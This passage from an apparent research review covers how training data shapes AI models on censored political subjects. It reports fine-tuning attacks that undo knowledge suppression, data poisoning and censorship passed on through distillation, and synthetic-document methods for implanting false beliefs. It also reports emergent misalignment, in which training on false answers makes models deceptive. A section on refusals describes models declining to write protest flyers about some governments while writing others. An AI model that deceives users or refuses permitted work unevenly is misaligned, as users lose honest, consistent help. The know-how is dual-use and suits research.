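The slope shows how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Ordinary steps lower the loss on the kept text so that the model predicts it better, while suppression steps raise the loss on medical text so that the model predicts it worse. The number *c* makes suppression steps larger than ordinary ones, and was 3 for the largest model and 5 for the others. The largest model took about 63,000 ordinary steps and 1,260 suppression steps, and the suppression steps added about 2% to the computation.

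Glarou and Jaggi attacked the models by training them on medical research articles from the PubMed database. They measured how many tokens each model needed to predict other PubMed articles as well as a model pretrained on all the data. The largest models needed 0.10 million tokens, less than one ordinary book, when only the filter had been used, and 2.09 million, or about 16 books, with suppression during pretraining.

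Suppressing the same subject after pretraining was much less effective. Glarou and Jaggi applied a standard unlearning method to the largest filtered model, and the attack took 0.15 million tokens. They also tried DETER's suppression method on the 521-million-weight model after pretraining, using the same documents. This increased the text needed for the attack by only 6%, while suppression throughout pretraining increased it to 13.5 times as much, for about the same loss of general knowledge. The ordinary steps between suppression steps probably help by repairing damage to other subjects, which lets the developer suppress the forbidden subject more strongly.

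A model's poor score on a suppressed topic does not reliably predict how long the suppression will last under a fine-tuning attack. Training software normally uses a running record of past adjustments to calculate the next one. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for learning and suppression. When they used a single record for both, the models scored far worse at medicine before the attack, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within its first few steps. Someone who tested the models only before an attack could therefore choose the less durable version.

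DETER became harder to undo as the models grew. Undoing it took 0.39 million tokens of text in the smallest model and 2.09 million in the largest, while undoing filtering alone took slightly less text in the largest model (0.10 million tokens) than in the smallest (0.13 million). But fine-tuning eventually undid every method, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once and tested only medicine, so they do not claim that the trend will continue in larger models or hold for dangerous subjects.

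Like filtering alone, the method does not produce a model that can defend the 1989 crackdown. Training the model on such a defence later would reintroduce part of the forbidden subject.

### Why the two filtering results differ so much

Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still had not caught up after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered medical model caught up after 0.10 million, about 3,000 times fewer. Some of the difference comes from scale, because *Deep Ignorance* used far more pretraining text. As a share of pretraining, its attack amounted to 0.055%, compared with 0.0005% for the medical model, a gap of a little over a hundredfold. This is a lower limit, because the *Deep Ignorance* models never fully recovered.

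The best-supported explanation is that the two teams measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions about particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, which also depends on knowing the usual style of a research paper. They also measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions at the point when its predictions of PubMed text had recovered. For the 521-million-weight models, the following figures show how much higher this loss was than the unfiltered model's loss before any attack.

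| Method | Medical text needed for recovery (tokens) | Extra loss on medical answers before the attack | Extra loss after recovery on PubMed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Removing medical tokens | 0.18 million | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.16 million | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 1.58 million | 5.33 | 2.32 |

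The model with only a document filter had recovered completely by one measure, but it had not recovered at all in the probability it gave to correct medical answers. On average, it still gave each token of a correct answer only about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. The two smaller sizes showed the same pattern. So 0.10 million tokens may be enough for a model to learn to write like a medical journal, but not enough to restore its medical knowledge.

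The attack also lowered the models' scores on questions about general subjects and biology, perhaps because training on articles made them worse at the question-and-answer format. This could have hidden a small gain in medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi compared the attacked models with an unfiltered model that had received no extra PubMed training. Before the attack, the filtered model was only slightly worse at predicting PubMed text, and a few steps of training on its style might have closed the gap without teaching the model much medicine. This is a conjecture, because they did not report what happens when the unfiltered model gets the same training.

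Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model looked much more ignorant than the model that had only been filtered. After fine-tuning on about as much text as one long book, its extra loss on medical answers fell from 5.35 to 1.63, nearly the filtered model's level.

A more complete filter helps, but it can't explain much of the difference. Removing individual medical words instead of whole documents multiplied the amount needed for the attack by 1.3 to 2.2. The document filter had already caught 99% of medical documents in a test. But many pages about other subjects mention medicine, and these passing mentions may have taught the filtered models enough to recover quickly.

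Model size is also an unlikely explanation. The largest *Deep Ignorance* models were nearly seven times the size of Glarou and Jaggi's largest, but in the medical experiments, bigger filtered models did not resist fine-tuning for longer. Size could still matter above one billion weights, where nobody has tested both measures on the same models.

The attacks may also have differed in strength. Glarou and Jaggi tried many training settings and reported the fastest result for each model. O'Brien and colleagues say they tuned their attacks but describe only one main setting, and they acknowledge that a different attack might extract more. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier research in which stronger attacks made supposedly durable safeguards fail much sooner. Nobody has shown that stronger attacks would have the same effect on the *Deep Ignorance* models.

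The breadth of a subject could also affect how quickly a model relearns it. Medical articles share a large vocabulary, so training on a few helps a model predict many others. Facts in hazardous biology are less connected, so a paper on one virus may not help a model answer a question about another. This would make medicine quick to recover by Glarou and Jaggi's measure and hazardous biology slow to recover by O'Brien's, but no experiment has varied breadth while keeping everything else the same.

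### A common test

The easiest way to compare the two results would be to repeat the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, which anyone can download, and track both how well they predict hazardous biology papers and how well they answer the questions. If the models soon predicted the papers as well as the unfiltered model did but still failed the questions, the choice of measure would explain most of the disagreement. If they recovered slowly by both measures, researchers would have to look for an explanation in the subject, the filter or the model's size. They should also search for the strongest attack, and train the unfiltered model on the same papers to distinguish gains from new knowledge from gains due to practice with the papers' style.

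A fuller test would compare filtered, unfiltered and DETER versions of new models at several sizes, with hazardous biology and medicine as separate forbidden subjects. Some test questions should cover facts missing from the attack text, to distinguish knowledge a model already had from knowledge it gained during the attack.

The researchers would also need a model trained without any text about the Tiananmen crackdown to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering of a political subject. They could fine-tune it on one history book at a time and count how many books it took before the model answered questions about the crackdown as well as an unfiltered one.

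## What missing and one-sided training data do to a model's answers

A model can give a one-sided account of a subject even if its developer never tried to filter or suppress anything. Governments delete some texts and publish others long before an AI company collects its training data, and the model learns from whatever the company finds.

### How deletion can reverse an answer

Suppose the web holds 1,000 articles containing the phrase "the army's actions in Beijing in 1989 were". The next word is "brutal" in 700 of them and "necessary" in 300. A model that has learned these articles well gives "brutal" a probability of 70%. Then suppose censors delete 90% of the critical articles before a company collects its training data. Only 70 critical articles remain alongside the 300 approving ones, and a model trained on them gives "necessary" a probability of 300/370, or 81%.

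Training has this effect because it adjusts a model to match the proportions in its text. A model that still gave "necessary" its original 30% would need an average of 1.51 bits to store the next word in the surviving articles, while one that gave it 81% would need only 0.70. The second model predicts its training text better but reflects what people wrote before the deletions less accurately, even if none of the surviving articles contains a false statement.

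A state could reach the same 81% by adding text instead. It would have to publish 2,700 more approving articles, for a total of 3,000 approving and 700 critical. The training data would then contain ten times as many critical articles as after the deletions. The model would be just as likely to call the army's actions necessary, but it would probably have learned much more about the killings.

The words before the phrase also affect what a model predicts next. After "Amnesty International said that", it should still predict "brutal". Similarly, a model answers a question in English mainly from English text, which Chinese censors cannot delete. If censorship of the web skews a model's answers, it should skew those in Chinese the most.

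Models' opinions also seem to follow their training data when no censor is involved. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared three open models with samples of the mostly English text used to train them. Every dataset had between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in the data correlated strongly with those in the models' answers (0.88, where 1 is the maximum). Most of the models already showed this pattern before post-training. But the study covered only eight issues, and the pretraining datasets contained such similar positions that it could not show whether a model trained on different opinions would answer differently.

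### Chinese state text in a public dataset

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for government influence in real training data and commercial models. They started with two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected. One held 530,694 articles that newspapers had printed from government scripts, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

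The researchers compared these with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article in either collection. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news websites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

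The researchers found 41 times as many matching documents in CulturaX as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair because it counts matching text copied anywhere on the web, but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised official language. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state collections and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. Five models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases almost exactly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Memorisation explains this better than guessing does. Official language is formulaic, so a model might guess some endings without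 having read them, but the researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the others.

### Further training on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model from Meta whose training data had included very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, matched to the scripted news by topic and year, and a third on other Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same fine-tuning in English so that it could answer questions.

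After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to political questions in Chinese that were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. A figure of 50% would have meant no change. The other two kinds of text also raised the percentage, but by less. The table summarises how each version answered "Is China an autocracy?" after training on 64,000 documents.

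| Further training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Other Chinese web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid system that separates the party from the government |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that fully reflects "people's democracy" |

The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese.

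This experiment is the study's best evidence of cause and effect, though it probably exaggerates what happens in a commercial model. Llama was trained on the state text last, and later training tends to influence a model more than earlier training. A commercial developer would mix that text with the rest of the training data. The 80% figure shows how often GPT-4o judged an answer more favourable, not by how much. The team got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They only added text, so the experiment cannot show what deleting critical articles would do.

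### Comparing answers across languages

Outsiders cannot pretrain a commercial model again on different text, so Waight and colleagues asked such models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which language each question had been in. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China than its answer to the English version 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

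The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more systems. Asking in Chinese drew the more favourable answer 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus, and 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for the more capable GPT-4o. In both pairs, the better model was more slanted. Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. The tilt towards China persisted with real people's questions about Xi or the Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

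To test whether the pattern held elsewhere, the team chose 37 countries, including Turkmenistan and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, and asked four models 6,051 questions in English and in the national languages. The models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the national one.

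The comparison between countries helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that people everywhere write more kindly about their own government. But it shows only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, and base their conclusion on all six together. A smaller test with national vaccination schedules suggested that health agencies influence models in a similar way, so any institution that publishes a lot of consistent text may do the same.

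The team tested commercial models between November 2023 and February 2025, and the companies have since replaced those models several times. The team reports that the results on memorisation, Chinese and the 37 countries held up when it repeated the tests on the newest models available at publication in 2026.

Training data also does not fully explain how Chinese models answer. The team found DeepSeek's R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. Like Pan and Xu's comparison of languages, this suggests that the developer's own choices affect the answers.

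### The same question in two Chinese scripts

Mainland China uses Simplified Chinese characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones. A researcher can therefore ask a question in both scripts without changing its words or grammar. For *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt used this to test seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They asked each model to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and, for comparison, 491 ordinary nouns.

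When asked in Simplified Chinese characters about the Uyghurs, ChatGPT described their farming, music and festivals, and ended with a sentence about "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in Traditional characters, it wrote about camps, surveillance and genocide.

Ahmed and colleagues looked for four signs of what they call censorship bias. They also asked the questions in English and requested an answer in one script or the other. The table shows how many of the seven models displayed each sign.

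| Sign of bias on sensitive subjects | Question in Chinese | Question in English, answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Different refusal rates in the two scripts | 6 | 6 |
| Less opinionated answers in Simplified | 4 | 6 |
| More Simplified answers that a classifier labels as resembling censored text | 4 | 3 |
| Weaker links between the subjects and words of praise or blame in Simplified | 3 | 0 |

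Every model showed at least one sign, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The refusal test counts a difference in either direction as a sign, and five of the seven models refused Chinese questions more often in Traditional characters than in Simplified. Together, the seven refused 9,835 times in Traditional and 7,850 times in Simplified, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, so many of the refusals probably result from ordinary safety training.

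A separate problem is that the classifier may react partly to regional word choice. It learned to recognise censored text by comparing Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia, and it then sorted 91% of news articles correctly. The researchers converted the Traditional answers to Simplified characters before scoring them, but that would leave in place any vocabulary specific to Taiwan or Hong Kong.

The difference in how opinionated the answers were is more convincing, because one would expect it if censors had removed opinions from the Simplified text. Earlier work by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts supports the same conclusion. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Yang and Roberts trained simple word-association models on the same two encyclopedias and found that the adjectives associated with subjects the Party censors were very different between the two.

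### Telling missing text from added text

Chinese text is both incomplete and one-sided, a combination Eddie Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem". The tests of commercial models measure the combined effect, so they cannot show how much each problem contributes.

Deleting criticism from training data and adding text to it should affect a model's answers differently. Deletion makes a model vaguer and less informed, and can only make existing claims more prominent, while added text can teach it new claims and official phrases. ChatGPT's bland Simplified Chinese answer about the Uyghurs looks more like the result of deletion, but Llama's reference to "people's democracy" clearly came from added text.

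The remedies also differ. A developer could find and remove the 3.1 million documents in CulturaX that match state text. The remaining Chinese text would still lack the articles that censors had deleted. The developer would have to replace those with text from archives or writers abroad, but could not recover what people were too afraid to write in the first place.

The invented example suggests a way to separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of one-sided opinion. Researchers could take a fairly free body of text, such as Taiwanese news, and train one model after deleting nine-tenths of the critical articles on a subject, and another after including each approving article ten times. The ratio of approving to critical articles would be the same in both training sets. If the first model answered fewer factual questions correctly than the second but its answers were equally favourable,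 the deletions would explain its missing knowledge, and the shared ratio would explain the opinions in both models' answers.

### Refusals to criticise foreign governments

Uneven political answers can have causes other than skewed data. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including DeepSeek. In March 2026 its staff asked the models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

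The Board also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions. They declined about equally often for both groups of countries, but when they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries. They usually mentioned the danger to protesters and seldom praised the government.

That suggests an explanation almost opposite to missing data. A model trained on many accurate reports of Thais going to prison for insulting the king may have learned that such a flyer could endanger the user. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law when it refused to write one. However, the Oversight Board warns that the reasons a model gives are not reliable evidence of why it refused. Some refusals cited a supposed rule against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote flyers attacking Donald Trump.

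Post-training probably affects refusals more than pretraining data does. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any requests for flyers or limericks. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers about Xi Jinping and all five about Cambodia's king. Google probably trained its two models on similar text, so a difference this large more likely comes from how it taught them to behave.

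Local law alone did not explain which flyers the models refused to write. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer about Xi but wrote every one about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, although Turkey was also in the restrictive group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers about Trump and all five about King Charles, but none about Xi, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king.

The Board does not claim to know the cause, and its test was not designed to find it. If censored text is responsible, refusals should be more common in the languages of the restrictive countries, but the Board used only English prompts, sent from Australia. Testing in those languages would help identify the cause, as would comparing each chat model with its base model.

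### Learning from a censored model's answers

Developers often train a "student" model on answers written by a more capable "teacher", a method called distillation. If the teacher is Chinese, its answers could carry censorship into a model made elsewhere. One study found no such transfer, but an August 2026 article based on it, on the Swedish news site Realtid, reported that it had happened. Staunstrup (2026) wrote in the article, *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* ("Chinese censorship leaks into American AI"), that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers could inherit Beijing's censorship.

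CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, ran that study in July, using DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by the company's founder under the name cgorlla, describes the test that followed. The team asked 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political pairs, the scores for DeepSeek's answers on Chinese and foreign subjects differed by 45 points. Every model taught by DeepSeek stayed within one point of the model it had started from.

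Semafor's headline *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* overstates the result. The student model gave a frank answer about camps in Xinjiang, but it began as an American model that had never had this censorship, so there was none to undo. The training examples were also about finance and contained nothing sensitive in China. The study is reassuring for a bank that wants a cheap financial model, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a developer copies a Chinese model's answers on every subject.

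In an earlier case with far more training, DeepSeek made six smaller models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, and each model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. Most of the censored answers concerned Tiananmen Square, so the training examples may have included a few of R1's refusals.

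A model easily picks up censorship from training examples that contain it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a developer who checked only those would not notice the censorship. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, and the model began to skip its reasoning on some ordinary science questions. When only ten examples were added, the model censored its answers to 82% of the Taiwan questions if the examples were stock statements, and 98.5% if they were flat refusals.

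A student model can even be more biased than its teacher. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), researchers planted a bias in a teacher model by corrupting a little of its training data. In one version of the experiment, the bias appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's answers and 76.9% of the student's.

Removing every mention of a forbidden subject may not be enough if the teacher and student models are closely related. In research on "subliminal learning", a teacher passed its preference for owls to a student through only lists of numbers. The effect appeared only when both started from the same or a very similar model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits also reached students through text that researchers had cleaned, even though the actions shown in that text should, if anything,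 have made the students more cautious. The paper suggests that training on a teacher's text pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student picks up habits that the text never shows.

CTGT's teacher and student models were unrelated, so its result fits this research. The company plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student such as Qwen, where inheritance is more likely. But Qwen already censors some subjects, so the team will have to separate the censorship the student inherits from the censorship it already had.

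*Imprinting* (2026) made one version of a teacher model more willing to accept harmful requests and another less willing, then trained students on both versions' correct answers to the same science and mathematics questions. The same design could test censorship, with R1 and Perplexity's uncensored R1 1776 as the two teachers. If two copies of one student learned only mathematics, each from a different teacher, and then answered questions about Tiananmen differently, the difference would have to come from the teachers.

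## Whether training on false statements damages a model's other beliefs and its conduct

Training a model to deny the 1989 crackdown might also change its accounts of Zhao Ziyang's fall or the arms embargoes, which make little sense without the killings, and might lead it to deceive users about matters unrelated to China. Nobody seems to have tested this by censoring a political topic, but researchers have trained models on false statements about baking, physics, arithmetic and recent news, and measured what else changed.

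### How researchers measure belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured all three signs of belief: what a model says, how it uses a claim in other tasks, and what its internal activity indicates. Among other false claims, they taught a model that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model for the right temperature and argued with it when it gave the wrong one. They also asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

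To examine internal activity, researchers use a simple classifier called a probe. As a model reads a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers run statements that they know to be true or false through the model, and the probe learns to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind of probe subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. It uses the result, *w*, to score a new statement with activations *a*:

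score = σ(*w* · *a*)

*w* · *a* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. A high score means the model's activations resemble those for true statements.

These measures can give conflicting results. A model may repeat a claim because it is playing a role, and a probe may respond to something that usually goes with truth, such as familiar wording. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that implanting a claim doesn't make it easier to know what a model believes, because researchers still have to check whether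 the implanting worked, using the same imperfect tests.

### How deeply a false claim can take hold

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three methods:

- **A system prompt** that argued for the claim as convincingly as possible.
- **Mechanistic editing**, which alters selected weights to replace one association with another.
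- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A language model received a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true. It then wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook pages and other documents set in that world. The team trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

With the system prompt, the model appeared to believe the claim. It used the claim in other tasks, and a standard probe classified the claim as true, but the model often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it. Mechanistic editing performed poorly on almost every measure. Training on synthetic documents worked best, and the trained model sometimes tried to persuade the other model that the claim was true. Giving a Qwen model more time to reason made little difference, and larger models held false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

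Results also depended on how plausible a claim was. In a stricter test of internal activity, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and searched its activations for any pattern that separated the false claims from the true ones.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Synthetic documents: belief under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Firm | Missed every claim |
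| An event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Firm | Missed 3 of 5 |
| A technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly firm | Detected |
| A gross falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Detected |

The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have picked up on that, so detection does not prove that the model disbelieved the false statements.

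Generating the documents cost only about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model, and belief usually began to appear with 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A censor would still find some events much harder to rewrite than others. The probability the original model gave a false claim predicted fairly well how deeply the team could implant it. Every current model has probably been trained on thousands of accounts of the Tiananmen crackdown, so a claim that nothing happened there would be hard to implant, more like the false law of gravity than the golfer's career. A small-town protest covered in only three news reports would be easy to erase.

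### Effects on other beliefs

If a model connects its facts, a new false belief should change related beliefs. One researcher tested this by training Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights on synthetic documents about three gross falsehoods. For each falsehood, a probe then scored 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true. One falsehood was that a new dwarf planet had been discovered, and one of its statements was that schools had updated their science curricula. The table shows the change in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

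| False claim | Claim itself, 3 billion weights | Related statements, 3 billion | Claim itself, 8 billion weights | Related statements, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| The results of sums depend on where you are | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

Training changed the smaller model's scores for related statements in all three cases, but it also changed the scores for unrelated statements, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath. The larger model's scores for unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, and its scores for related ones changed clearly in only one case. A censor would probably prefer the larger model's behaviour because the false claim had little effect on other statements, although such a model would hold inconsistent beliefs.

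The same experiments found signs of more general damage. Before training, the larger model's average score for obvious truths was 0.88 higher than for obvious falsehoods, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. Training on the three false claims cut this gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left it unchanged, but training on mathematics cut it to 0.75, so much of the damage may come from any large shift in the kind of training text, whether or not that text is false.

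In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) found a larger effect on models' answers about well-known facts. They continued pretraining Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on text about 52 such facts, for example that the cheetah is the fastest-running animal. Part of the text replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as the tiger. When a tenth of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to about 30% when half was false and to more than 55% when at least nine-tenths was. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the false one instead of becoming unsure.

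The models also became much worse at HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Training without false text lowered these scores only modestly. Results on truthfulness and harmlessness were mostly stable, and the largest model's logic score went up, which is hard to explain. The training was extreme because it consisted only of restatements of 52 facts. After about 1,000 steps, the models began to justify their false answers in repetitive loops, and a model in that condition may fail a common-sense test for reasons unrelated to its beliefs.

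The false answers also carried over poorly to Russian. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in that language, the models were less accurate than before, but often gave an unclear answer instead of the false one they had learned in English. A censor who wanted the same false account in every language might therefore have to write it in each one.

### Training text that says a claim is false

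State media sometimes mention a forbidden claim in order to deny it, but a model trained on such articles may still come to believe the claim. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes evidence of this. Mayne and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each of six absurd claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Training on these documents raised a Qwen model's average rate of belief from 2.5% to 92.4%. When the team added notices that the claims were entirely false, the rate still reached 88.6%. When the documents also named the real winner, it was 39.9%.

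The wording of the warning seems to matter. In a small follow-up, *gabeorosan's shortform* found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. They believed the document significantly less when the warning attributed it to a known writer of fiction or had a credible expert reject it.

If political text works the same way, an article that describes the shootings in detail and calls them a Western invention could teach a model that soldiers shot people. A censor would do better to use text that never mentions the shootings.

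### Why false biology documents failed

Misleading a model about a whole field is harder than implanting one claim. As an extra defence for their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific papers that defined the subject they had filtered out. One version contained errors meant to go unnoticed by a non-expert. In the other, Claude changed the text radically and repeatedly referred to school-level cell biology. The team mixed the false papers into the data for the last stage of training.

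The false papers may have slowed relearning slightly during later attacks, but they gave no clear advantage over filtering alone. They often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of hazardous biology, although false text should not teach true facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately left the models with no coherent false account to learn. Experiments by Slocum and colleagues support this explanation. Their models believed false claims much more strongly when the training documents were consistent with one invented world and stated its claims directly. Making the documents more realistic or attributing them to respected institutions mattered much less. When a state press prints the same script in hundreds of newspapers, the articles are consistent in this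 way, which may help to explain why a few thousand of them changed Llama's answers about China so much.

### Wrong answers and bad conduct

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can change its behaviour in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

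A censor's training examples would look much less harmful. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues tested in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) whether training on false but harmless answers can have the same effect. They mainly used Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, with questions on school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

The researchers first told the model to answer questions incorrectly, then had it rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated how wrong each answer was from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five groups, with 1,672 questions in each of the mathematics groups. For a smaller Qwen model that they also tested, a mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one of the worst had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Before training, they removed the instruction to be wrong and any answer that hinted that it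 was false, which left only questions and confident wrong answers.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each group and asked each copy open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. The copy trained on the mildest mathematical errors gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, compared with more than 60% for the copy trained on the worst. Misalignment also rose with the severity of the errors in the other three subjects. The models lost little general knowledge, so a general loss of competence does not explain the misalignment. Their activations shifted most along directions that the researchers associate with dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative cunning.

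Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the cause is a conflict between what the model says and what it believes. After training, the models answered open questions wrongly, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On this view, a model that learns to say what it does not believe becomes more deceptive in general.

Grossly wrong answers are also more careless and absurd than mildly wrong ones, however, and a model might learn to be a bad assistant from that alone. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a slightly different pattern after training on bad advice, with subtly wrong advice leading to a little more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. But the bad advice was harmful as well as false, and the study graded it by how obvious the errors were to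 a reader and did not measure how strongly the model disbelieved it.

### Twelve single facts

A developer who changes one fact is closer to a censor than one who trains a model on thousands of absurd answers. For a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that Qwen clearly believed, including that Britain voted to leave the European Union. They wrote 120 questions about each and generated three sets of answers:

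- **True answers**, for comparison.
- **Instructed falsehoods.** The model that wrote the answers had orders to base them on a false claim, such as that Remain had won, and never to admit that it was false.
- **A coherent false story.** The model that wrote the answers had a description of a world in which Remain had won, with the consequences that followed, and an assurance that this was true.

The researchers again removed these instructions before training. Every model trained on falsehoods learned to state the false claim. To estimate how much belief in the truth remained, the researchers measured how much higher a probe scored the true version than the false one.

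Among models trained on instructed falsehoods, those that kept more belief in the truth behaved worse. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on a set from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. A false claim about Pluto caused more misalignment than this pattern predicts, and the 0.96 figure seems to exclude it.

The coherent story caused less misalignment than the instructed falsehood for 11 of the 12 facts. It also implanted the falsehood more deeply, so the probe scored the false version as more likely than the true one in most cases. This comparison is the study's best evidence that belief matters, because both methods use the same false claim.

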